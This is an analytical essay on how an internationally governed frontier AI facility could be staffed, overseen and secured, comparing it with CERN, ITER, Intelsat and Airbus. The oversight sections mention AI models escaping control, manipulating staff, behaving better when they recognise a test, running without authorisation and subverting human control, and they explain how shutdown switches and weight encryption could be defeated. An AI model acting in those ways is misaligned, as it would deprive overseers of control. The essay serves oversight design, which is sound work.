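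The comparison with biosafety works best for matching precautions to danger. *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI* explains that containment levels rise with the risk from the organism and the work. It suggests that, for AI, a model's ability to copy itself might take the place of infectivity. The joint laboratory that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose could similarly set lighter rules for staff who work with its less dangerous models.

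But biologists at a Level 4 laboratory mostly publish what they learn, since containment is meant to hold only the virus. A frontier AI laboratory would have to contain what its researchers know as well as the AI itself, because a researcher who remembered a better training method could take it to any country with enough chips. Level 4 laboratories are also mostly national institutions. Their number is rising rapidly, with most new construction in Asia, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023). Their rules are useful to one government vetting its own laboratory, but offer little help to several governments that have to vet one together.

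### What CERN and ITER do

CERN has almost none of these controls. It employs fewer than 3,000 staff, while about 12,000 visiting scientists of more than 100 nationalities use its machines. Most of the visitors work for universities and institutes, and many come from non-member countries, including the United States and China. They can take home what they learn because CERN must make its results public. Hausenloy and colleagues write that CERN scientists who handle classified information need SECRET-level clearance, but CERN does no military work, so it is an odd precedent for MAGIC.

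Even CERN has had to exclude people for political reasons. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and later decided not to renew CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access. The council excluded institutions rather than a nationality, so Russians employed elsewhere could stay. CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, an international body near Moscow that Russia largely funds.

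CERN took more than two and a half years to complete the break, and the delay carried little risk because the departing scientists knew few secrets. A frontier AI facility might need to cut off a member's staff within hours, and they would still leave with what they knew. Its founding treaty should therefore say whether a researcher may stay as an individual if their government withdraws or breaks the rules. CERN's distinction between employer and nationality is a fair starting point, but a hostile government can still pressure a researcher's relatives at home.

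ITER splits its workforce between a central organisation and seven national or regional agencies. The central organisation employs about a thousand people from the member countries. Each agency hires its own staff at home, contracts with local companies and delivers finished components. This gives every member jobs and know-how without moving everyone to France. It has also allowed Russia to remain a member, and Russia delivered one of the reactor's large ring-shaped magnets after invading Ukraine.

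An AI facility could divide its work in a similar way. National agencies could clean data, pay experts to label it, build safety tests and adapt finished models to local languages, while a smaller central team trained the models and handled the weights. Abecassis and colleagues already want bridge powers to share the cost of cleaning and labelling data, work that would suit national agencies. The arrangement would give many countries useful work but little insight into the central team, so it would only partly solve MAGIC's problem.

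### The Five Eyes and a private contractor

Forethought begins with the Five Eyes countries because they have shared intelligence since the 1940s. Starting there could save years of negotiation over clearances and secure networks. However, four of the nine proposed founders are outside the group, and their clearance practices differ. Japan, for example, began a clearance system for sensitive economic information only in May 2025. Most AI researchers at private companies have never had a security clearance.

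Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors. The draft treaty does not say which nationalities the contractor may employ. The company would choose its staff under the law of the country where they worked. The other founding countries could own part of the resulting models even if none of their citizens had helped build them.

If the site were in the United States, the American government could restrict its staff without a vote of the members. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident. The government could extend those controls to the project's training methods and require a licence for every Dutch or Japanese researcher on a work visa. If it classified the work, staff would need security clearances, and only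 American citizens can get an ordinary one.

Such rules would also shrink the pool of staff. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become American citizens, but a contractor that could hire only nationals of the nine founders might still lose a large part of its team.

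Intelsat's members had some experience of American restrictions on satellite technology. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967) allowed the government to refuse it to countries that would use it in ways inconsistent with the single global system. Officials would enforce this through licences for arms and other exports. The restrictions covered complete satellites, detailed engineering drawings, manufacturing processes and launches, but not ordinary scientific publications or the information that Intelsat's 1964 Special Agreement required the parties to disclose.

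The policy therefore kept technology from members that wanted to compete with Intelsat, but did not override their rights under the treaty. Under this policy, the United States agreed in the early 1970s to launch the French and West German Symphonie satellites only if they were limited to experimental use. But that condition strengthened the French case for a European rocket, Ariane, which later took much of the world's commercial launch business.

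The rules affected Intelsat more directly after February 1996, when a Chinese rocket carrying one of its satellites crashed just after launch. The US government accused the satellite's American maker, Loral, of illegally helping Chinese engineers investigate the failure. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing agreed to pay $32 million the following year over similar cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair. Congress had meanwhile returned satellite licensing to the State Department from March 1999. The department's arms-export rules count international organisations as foreign persons, so an American manufacturer could need a licence to give Intelsat technical data about a satellite it was buying, even though Intelsat's headquarters were in Washington.

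The same definition would apply to Intelsat for AGI if the United States put frontier AI under its arms-export rules. The international body would own the models, but its American contractor might need permission to explain how they worked. The allies' best protection would be a disclosure clause in the treaty, since the 1967 policy respected the disclosure clause in Intelsat's treaty. The allies should also ask for a fixed number of posts inside the contractor, including on the teams that train the models and control access to the weights.

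Britain's experience with the F-35, Belfield's preferred analogy, suggests that this would be hard to get. Britain was the most important foreign partner in the programme, and in 2006 it threatened to withdraw unless it received enough technical information to operate and upgrade the aircraft independently. It received assurances and stayed. Three years later an American official said that no partner would receive the aircraft's source code.

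### Whether the researchers would come

Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about recruitment. They looked at the 100 most-cited people who used the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar in October 2025, and found that 87 came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. They therefore think bridge powers might "call home" a large proportion of leading AI researchers, or even a majority, by offering high salaries, enough compute and a responsible mission.

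The count is good evidence that leading AI researchers are very international, since only 13 of the 100 both came from the United States or China and worked in one of them. But it doesn't measure how many could be called home. A Canadian professor who has never left Toronto would be among the other 87. So would an Indian engineer who has spent twenty years at Google, although India might not join the partnership, and an American teaching in London, for whom going home would mean returning to the United States.

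Citations are also a poor guide to who can build a frontier model. They accumulate over a career, so they favour older researchers. Many of the people who train today's models are young engineers whose employers publish little about their methods. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading laboratories rely on trade secrets. Researchers also choose their own labels on Google Scholar, so the list leaves out anyone who prefers "deep learning" or has no profile. A more useful survey would start with the teams that trained the latest models and establish who would move, for what salary and under which security rules.

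Abecassis and colleagues cite Meta as a company that struggled to reach the frontier despite plenty of computing power and data, in part because it had too few leading researchers. This supports their view that talent matters, but it also suggests how hard recruitment could be for a new partnership. Meta could pay far more than any public body, and in 2025 it reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth over $100 million. The partnership would have to attract researchers of similar calibre with less money and fewer chips.

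Some people will accept lower pay for public work. OpenAI and Google alumni work at the British government's AI Security Institute, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But the institute tests other developers' models, which takes far fewer people than building one. Its staff can also return to industry, whereas MAGIC's non-compete clauses would make joining it close to a final career choice.

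Forethought cites foreign talent as a reason for the United States to favor a shared project. Researchers from other countries might become nervous about helping to build AGI if America alone would control it, and a shared project would reassure them. It could also attract Americans who would not work for their own government, and make them more willing to put up with burdensome security. The allies could threaten to ban their citizens from American AI projects, but a ban would be difficult to enforce against people who already live in California, many of whom could become American citizens.

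All these arguments weaken as AI does more of the research. Abecassis and colleagues expect frontier models that approach or surpass human ability to speed up innovation in every other part of AI development. A project that already had such models might need a few hundred excellent people instead of several thousand, and could vet them more thoroughly. A project that started late would gain less, because its rivals would have better models.

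### Whether more nationalities mean more leaks

Forethought lists weaker information security as a drawback of an international project, because such a project involves more actors than a purely American one. Each member's intelligence service might want to place someone inside, and each member's offices could be an easier target than the laboratory. Staff could also pass on information openly by briefing the governments that sent them.

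Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that a very large project can keep secrets. It kept the bomb secret from the American public, but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave Soviet intelligence detailed information about the plutonium bomb. The Americans had relied on Britain's assurances about him. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the same laboratory, and David Greenglass, an American machinist, also passed on secrets about the design. Excluding the British would have kept out the best-placed spy, but at least two others would have remained.

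The number of people with access probably matters more than their nationality. Suppose each American on the staff had a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking the main secrets in a given year, and each foreigner was three times as likely to leak them. With 2,000 Americans and no foreigners, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33 per cent. If half were foreign, it would be 55 per cent. If only 100 people had access, half of them foreign, it would be about 4 per cent. These figures are invented, and real spies do not act independently, but foreigners would have to be far more likely to leak than this for an all-American staff of 2,000 to be safer than a mixed group of 100.

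Limiting access can slow research, because researchers solve problems by talking to one another. At Los Alamos, General Leslie Groves wanted to compartmentalize the work strictly, but Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to allow open discussion among the scientists, who met at a weekly colloquium. This openness helped them build the bomb quickly, but it also helped Klaus Fuchs gather secrets for the Soviet Union. An AI facility could restrict access to model weights more tightly than the discussion of ideas, because most researchers can work through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. Training methods would be much harder to protect, because researchers can remember them.

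A joint project might also get better protection than a private company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. Several governments could contribute counterintelligence, and members with a guaranteed share of the results would have less reason to steal them. If China stayed outside Forethought's project, that incentive would do little to restrain it.

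How much a leak matters depends on who receives it. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory partly so that American and Chinese researchers can learn each other's methods. It would therefore need to guard its secrets only from everyone else. In Forethought's allied project, sharing some knowledge would also protect the smaller members. If the United States seized the American data centres, the allies could run and improve the model on the remaining half of the computers only if enough of their own citizens had worked on it.

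## Who can inspect, stop or release a model

The people who train a model will often be the first to notice that something is wrong with it, but in a joint facility several governments would have a say in how to respond. They would have to decide whether a training run could start and continue, what tests the model had to pass, who could use it, and whether its weights could ever leave the site. They would also need a way to enforce those decisions against the country hosting the computers.

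### Approving a training run

Cass-Beggs and colleagues divide the decision to build a system among separate bodies. A scientific commission would estimate how dangerous a planned system was, using tests of existing models and rough indicators such as training compute. An agency would write common safety standards, accredit the national bodies that license ordinary developers, and recommend whether the joint laboratory should build the system. A political council would authorise the training run if the likely benefits to the world justified it, and the laboratory would carry it out. An adjudicator would hear disputes between states and send its findings, with any proposed penalties, to the council.

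Under this scheme the laboratory does not judge its own plans, and the scientists do not have to bargain over who benefits. Where scientists disagree about a risk, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators to rely on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. But the council sets the limits between the four tiers of risk, so governments that wanted a model could raise the limit instead of disputing the estimate. The adjudicator could not stop them, because it only makes recommendations to the council. The paper gives no voting rule for the council, so it is unclear how many governments this would take.

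Forethought leaves more to the members' votes. Its draft treaty does not list the approval of a training run among the major decisions, so a simple majority of votes would be enough, and the United States would hold that majority. The allies would have more influence beforehand, because two-thirds of the votes would be needed to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards a developer must have in place before its models reach each new level of capability. The project would also rule on members' requests to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP on their own. The United States could apparently approve requests from its own companies, as long as it accepted checks to confirm that the models could not automate much of AI research.

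The main limit in the original MAGIC proposal is a technical standard, and nobody has the job of approving runs. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals that includes MAGIC, comes closest to naming someone, as it would let innovation go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had found it safe and beneficial. Leaders and experts could easily disagree, and the text does not explain whose view would prevail.

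### MAGIC's demand for proof

MAGIC has good reason to build provably safe systems as capable as existing models before it builds anything more capable. Models of that capability are already in use, so a failed attempt would add little danger, and the researchers would learn whether their safety methods work before depending on them.

Hausenloy and colleagues mention two possible designs. One imitates human reasoning, so that people can predict its limits. The other separates the part that models the world from the parts that plan and act. They admit there is little evidence for such designs and that an ordinary model with more compute would outperform them. This is one reason they want to ban training elsewhere.

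No one was close to such a proof in 2026. A proof needs a precise statement of what the system must do or never do, which engineers can write for conventional software. In 2009, Australian researchers finished proving that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 has about 9,000 lines of code, and the work took roughly twenty person-years. For neural networks, researchers can prove narrow claims, such as that tiny changes to a particular image's pixels will not change a small classifier's answer. But nobody has a mathematical definition of "does not help anyone build a weapon" or "does not deceive its operators", and better theorem-proving would not provide one.

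Developers are far from being able to prove a model safe, so they rely on evidence from tests and everyday use, which experts can read in different ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had unusually wide access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

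Applied literally, the rule would stop MAGIC at its first step. It is also harder to meet now than in 2023, because "existing capabilities" then meant GPT-4 and today's models are far stronger. MAGIC could fix its starting point at GPT-4's level or accept a numerical limit on risk instead of proof.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where regulators typically want the chance of severe core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. They could run that many fairly cheaply, but it is much harder to make the tests resemble real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

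### Stopping a run

Hausenloy and colleagues want constant oversight during training and a way to abort a run if dangerous abilities appear, because a system might improve too quickly for a later audit to help. They do not say who would give the order, and neither do Cass-Beggs and colleagues, whose council could presumably withdraw its authorisation but might need days to meet. Under Forethought's plan, the American majority could stop a run by vote, and the other founders' leaders would have shutdown switches.

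*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, describes a much more detailed procedure for a purely American government project. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run by contacting one designated colleague. Senior staff would take turns in that role, and whoever held it would have no contact with the model, in case the model had learned to manipulate people.

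Anyone who requested a halt might have an hour to justify it to the internal compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the case would go to the project's board within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. The US president could also order a halt. Toyota similarly lets any assembly worker who suspects a defect pull a cord to stop the line.

Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could slow the project if staff had the power to halt training, and suggests requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour. A weaker rule would let staff request a pause but not impose one. Sabotage is a greater worry in a joint facility, where a government might use its own nationals to delay the others. Even so, letting staff impose a short halt seems worth the risk. Developers save copies of the weights regularly during training, so a short halt would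 set them back a few hours at most, whereas they might never regain control of a model that had escaped it.

### Testing and using the model

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because companies use their models internally long before then. A misaligned model could start running without authorisation inside the company or corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind a recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

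Hastings-Woodhouse would put checkpoints before training, after its main phase, before any internal use, and before each expansion of the model's permissions. At each one, technical staff would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. She concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause at some point.

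Forethought's draft makes deployment a major decision but does not define the term. If it means only offering the model to customers, the American majority could decide alone to use the model for AI research inside the project. That use could lead most quickly to superintelligence, so the allies should insist that the treaty count it as deployment.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let the joint laboratory use its models only for shared global purposes. MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for scientific problems, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and would check the systems' results before publishing them. General-purpose systems would come later, if the narrow ones proved safe enough.

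### Releasing the weights

A facility can withdraw access to a model it runs itself, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. Under the CIGI scheme, the weights of a high-risk model could leave the laboratory only if licensed developers were allowed to hold them, which would require the commission to lower its estimate of the danger or the council to raise the limit.

Forethought would require a two-thirds vote both to deploy a model and to release weights. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends simple majorities for reversible, lower-risk decisions and supermajorities for decisions that may be irreversible. By that reasoning, releasing weights, which cannot be undone, should be harder to approve than deployment and might need the consent of every founder.

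MAGIC's security rules seem to rule out releasing weights, but Hausenloy and colleagues also worry about releasing methods. If MAGIC's researchers found a way to get the same ability from a smaller and less opaque model, anyone who applied the method to the largest available models might get much more powerful ones. This is one reason MAGIC would screen its findings before sharing them.

| Decision | MAGIC | CIGI's joint lab | Intelsat for AGI |
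|---|---|---|---|
| Start a run | World leaders and AI experts | Council, on the agency's recommendation | Simple majority, under a scaling policy that needs two-thirds |
| Stop a run | Nobody named | Nobody named | Simple majority, or founders' leaders by switch |
| Judge the tests | Nobody named, but the standard is proof | Commission | Nobody named |
| Allow use | Nobody named | Council, inside the lab only | Two-thirds |
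| Release weights | Not covered | Possible only if the model moves to a lower risk tier | Two-thirds |

### Shutdown switches and divided keys

Votes would protect the allies only while the United States respected them, so Forethought proposes two physical safeguards. The leadership of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights, "if technically feasible", and divide them among the founders so that unlocking them required the agreement of six of the nine. The founders would have to add both safeguards to the draft treaty, which mentions neither.

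The division could use secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme chooses a line that equals 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16).

Any two points determine the line. The holders of (1, 10) and (2, 13) can see that y rises by 3 when x rises by 1, so the secret, which is the value of y at x = 0, must be 10 − 3 = 7. Someone with only (1, 10) can draw a line from that point to any value at x = 0, so they cannot tell which value is the secret. Real systems choose the slope at random and use a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

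For six of nine founders, the line becomes a curve that takes six points to determine:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the secret and the other five coefficients are random. Each founder holds one point. Any six founders can recover s, while five together learn nothing about it. If four founders refuse, only five points remain and the weights stay locked.

The lock would treat all founders equally, although the United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity. Six allies could unlock a model without the United States, which is absent from 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders. The American government might object, but the allies would need this power if the United States seized its half of the computers.

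The project could encrypt the weights with a short key and divide the key, rather than the weights themselves, which might take up 2 terabytes. Every founder could then store a complete encrypted copy. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, protects backups of one of its most important keys in a similar way, with seven holders, five of whom must cooperate.

### Whether the guards would hold

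A chip has to read the weights to run the model. Computing on encrypted numbers is possible, but it is at least thousands of times slower, which rules it out for a frontier model. Once six founders had unlocked a model for daily use, the unencrypted weights would be in the memory of thousands of chips, half of them in the United States. The divided key would therefore protect a backup, or a finished model awaiting approval, much better than a model in constant use.

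Secure hardware is a partial answer. Some recent AI chips can work inside a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, and the founders could release the key only to chips that proved they were running approved software. But the host has physical access to the machines, and in 2025 academic researchers showed that an attacker with about $1,000 of equipment and access to a server's memory could extract keys from such protected areas. The founders could add sealed racks, cameras and a multinational guard to at least make tampering slow and visible.

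Someone might also have copied the weights before the founders locked them. During training, the contractor's machines would hold the weights in readable form and save them at regular intervals. The project could encrypt each saved copy automatically, with a key that no country held alone, and limit how much data could leave the site. At 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need about five and a half years to send out 2 terabytes. That limit would defeat most spies, but a government that controlled the building could carry out the storage drives.

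The host could also disable the switches by cutting the cable or replacing the control equipment. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a secure data centre should have no connection to outside networks, which would rule out a remote switch altogether. In her account, the president would have to relay the order through someone on site. Each founder of a joint facility could station an officer there, but the host could remove these officers.

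A better switch would stop the chips unless they received a new code every day. The founders' officers could carry the codes in by hand, so the site would not need an outside network connection. If the host expelled the officers or cut cables, the chips would still stop. To keep them running, the host would have to defeat the chips themselves, which is harder. However, chipmakers would first need to build in this feature and protect it against tampering.

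Any founder could also misuse its switch, for example by stopping a training run to win a trade concession. An outside attacker would need to break into only the least secure of the nine governments. If each founder had a 1 per cent chance of causing a wrongful shutdown in a given year, the chance of at least one would be almost 9 per cent. Requiring several founders to act together would prevent most of these shutdowns but might be too slow in an emergency.

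The founders could adapt Hastings-Woodhouse's rule for staff so that any one founder could stop a run for a day and four could extend the halt. Four founders could already keep the weights locked, so this would not create a new veto. The shutdown switches should also work separately at each site, so that the allies could shut down a seized American data centre without disabling their own.

With these changes, the guards would be worth having, mainly because they would give the allies time and warning. They would not stop a host that had prepared for months and was willing to take its chips apart. The allies' own computers and encrypted copies would still matter more than the guards.

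### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest existing practice to inspection inside a joint facility is private and only a few months old. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. The companies have since kept these promises to very different degrees.

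Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of its conclusions. The team uses company equipment and internal tools, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

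In its November assessment, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and to indicate which redactions affected its findings. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but must trust METR's judgement of it.

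OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

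Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week pilot unusually clearly:

- Its staff may examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited written reasoning and selected safety tests.
- OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
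- OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because Apollo's main argument for placing assessors inside companies is that danger can arise before release. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which also bar it from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

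Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

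Critics also question whether the assessors are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Funding is another concern. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from inside the company, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding such work.

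Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI differ from bank supervisors mainly in having less power. A bank supervisor acts for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank cannot remove the supervisor. The assessors can publish a warning, but they cannot halt a training run or block a release. A treaty could give state inspectors at a joint facility those powers, just as France's nuclear regulator has comparable powers by treaty at ITER.

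An inspector from a member government might pass training methods to researchers at home, whereas METR has no frontier model of its own to improve. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence would apply even more strongly to a government that might leave the project and start a rival one. The members could instead hire assessors such as METR for the technical work, pay them from the common budget, and have them report in full to a small office that answers to all the founders. Neither the contractor nor the host should be able to choose or dismiss the assessors.

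## Who pays, who builds and whether it could reach the frontier

A joint facility would compete for chips and researchers with companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars in a year. Its members would have to agree on who funds it, who does the engineering and what each country gets in return. CERN, ITER and Intelsat settled these questions in very different ways, with much smaller budgets than today's AI companies have.

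### Contributions and shares

CERN's members pay cash every year, roughly in proportion to national income. Together they contribute around 1.3 billion Swiss francs (about $1.6 billion), of which Germany pays about a fifth. This income is steady but hard to increase. When the estimated cost of the Large Hadron Collider rose by nearly a fifth in 2001, the members did not raise their contributions, so CERN cut other work, took out a loan and opened the collider later than planned. An AI training cluster that opened two years late, unlike a collider, probably could not be the best in the world.

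Intelsat's members invested in it through quotas that covered an estimated initial cost of $200 million, and telephone companies and broadcasters paid to use the satellites. The members shared the revenue that remained after operating costs, and for much of its history Intelsat aimed to pay them about 14 per cent a year on their capital. COMSAT raised $200 million in 1964 by selling shares to telephone companies and the public, so American taxpayers did not have to fund the US quota. Under the permanent agreement, each member's share was based on its use of the system, so a country that made more calls paid more and owned more of the system.

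Forethought also wants members to invest in return for a share of the profits, but it fixes the founders' shares in advance. Countries in good standing would pay nothing for their 10 per cent, so the other shareholders would have to cover the cost. If they split it in proportion to their equity, the United States would pay 58 per cent of the total, the other eight founders 17 per cent between them, and the buyers of the shares for sale the remaining quarter.

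Those buyers would pay in stages. Suppose the project sold four equal stakes, one before each training run, and each run cost 2.4 times as much as the last, the yearly growth that Abecassis and colleagues project. For the sales to cover the same fraction of each run's cost, the fourth would have to raise almost fourteen times as much as the first. Investors might pay that while the models kept improving, but after one disappointing model the governments might have to fund the next run themselves. Investors would also want a quick return, which fits badly with Forethought's aim of slowing down at critical moments.

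### What payment in kind did to ITER

ITER's members deliver about nine-tenths of their contributions as parts. Each wanted its own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so the negotiators split even single components between countries. Six of the seven members made superconductor for the same set of magnets, and Europe and South Korea each built part of the vacuum vessel. Governments also found it easier to spend money at home than to send it to France.

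However, the central organisation designed parts that it did not buy. A design change in France could raise costs for an agency on another continent, which had its own budget and could resist the change. After a critical management review in 2013, the members gave the next director-general more authority over the agencies and created a reserve fund to pay for changes. Payment in kind also left the project exposed to national politics. The US Congress provided almost none of the roughly $160 million requested for ITER in 2008.

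In 2006 ITER's members expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2016. By 2016 they had moved that date to 2025. Under the plan announced in July 2024, research operations start in 2034 and the main fusion experiments in 2039, and the cost rises by about €5 billion from ITER's earlier estimate of around €20 billion. Nobody knows the total, because the members' agencies pay their own suppliers and do not all publish what they spend. The US Department of Energy once estimated $65 billion, which ITER disputed.

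ITER's planned start slipped nine years, from 2025 to 2034, but its main fusion experiments slipped by only four, because ITER dropped a brief, largely symbolic first plasma in favour of starting later with a more complete machine. Payment in kind probably made ITER's problems slower and more expensive to fix, but some of them would have happened under any system of payment. The pandemic closed factories, no one had built such a reactor before, and the two misaligned vessel sections that the French regulator would not let ITER weld together both came from the same member, South Korea.

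Forethought's draft treaty would let members contribute money, services or products, and Abecassis and colleagues also want contributions in kind. Their plan could avoid ITER's worst difficulties if members mainly contributed computing time. An hour on one chip is much like an hour on another of the same type, so the project could replace a late or faulty contribution by renting computing time. It would be far riskier to have one country write the training software and another prepare the data without a central team that could overrule both.

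### An Airbus for AI

Abecassis and colleagues adapted their comparison of bridge powers' options from *An Airbus for AI* (2025), a paper by the Public AI Network. They cite Airbus alongside CERN as a precedent. French and German companies founded Airbus in 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers, and Spanish and British companies joined later that decade. The partners divided the work much as ITER's members do. Britain made the wings, Germany made much of the fuselage, and France assembled the aircraft.

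Unlike ITER, Airbus had customers. Governments lent it much of the money to develop new aircraft and recovered the loans through a charge on each one sold, so the public shared the losses if an aircraft sold poorly. Bridge powers could lend to an AI developer on similar terms and take a share of its licence fees. But the developer would have far less time to repay the loan, because a frontier model may be out of date within a year, while an airliner can sell for decades.

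The division of work caused trouble at Airbus too. In 2006 the company found that wiring made in Germany did not fit its new A380, partly because the teams in Hamburg and Toulouse used different versions of the same design software. The aircraft was about two years late. Airbus took more than thirty years to overtake Boeing in annual deliveries. Its history is a good precedent for governments willing to support a commercial challenger for a generation, but it gives little reason to expect that a joint project could reach the frontier by 2028.

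### Who would do the building

CERN's staff design and run its accelerators, and outside companies make the parts. Three companies manufactured the 1,232 main magnets of the Large Hadron Collider to CERN's design. CERN could supervise them closely because it employed some of the world's best accelerator engineers, whereas a new AI organisation would start without a comparable team.

Intelsat solved that problem by appointing a manager. Under the interim agreements, COMSAT designed, bought and operated the satellites for the members, subject to the governing committee's policies. It invited bids from companies in the member countries, and Hughes Aircraft of California built Early Bird. When bids were equally good, COMSAT was supposed to spread the contracts roughly in proportion to the members' quotas. But few European companies could match American experience, and American suppliers won most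 of the early work.

COMSAT was also Intelsat's largest owner, and it represented the United States on the committee that supervised its work as manager. The Europeans had good reason to worry about this conflict of interest, and the permanent agreement eventually ended COMSAT's management role. The arrangement did produce working satellites quickly, with the first in orbit less than eight months after the agreements were signed.

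Forethought's proposed project would hire one or more leading AI companies. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, both to attract them and to keep well ahead of any rival. Choosing a company and giving any company the right to commercialise the work would each require a two-thirds vote.

A company building AGI would be much harder to supervise than Hughes was. COMSAT's engineers could write down how many telephone calls a satellite had to carry and test whether it did. Nobody can specify AGI that way, and the contractor would understand the system better than the officials paying for it. After two or three training runs, the members might be unable to change contractor without losing a year. They would be in a stronger position if they hired two companies for the early work, employed enough engineers to check both, and had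 the right to take over the contractor's team when the contract ended.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose combining in-house teams with outside contracts. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund researchers in universities and companies, as they do at DARPA, the American defence research agency. In-house teams would turn the best results into large models and handle the sensitive work. One expert board would check that projects served the institution's mission, and another would advise on scaling and deployment. This arrangement would make the members less dependent on a single company, but the institution would have to recruit a frontier team from scratch.

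### What the frontier costs

The Centre for Future Generations estimated that its European institution would need €30–35 billion over the first three years, roughly $34–40 billion. Most of the money would come from the EU, member countries and companies, and the institution would add to it by licensing technology and renting out spare computers. Abecassis and colleagues do not ask for a particular sum, but they project what the leading developers will spend:

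| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

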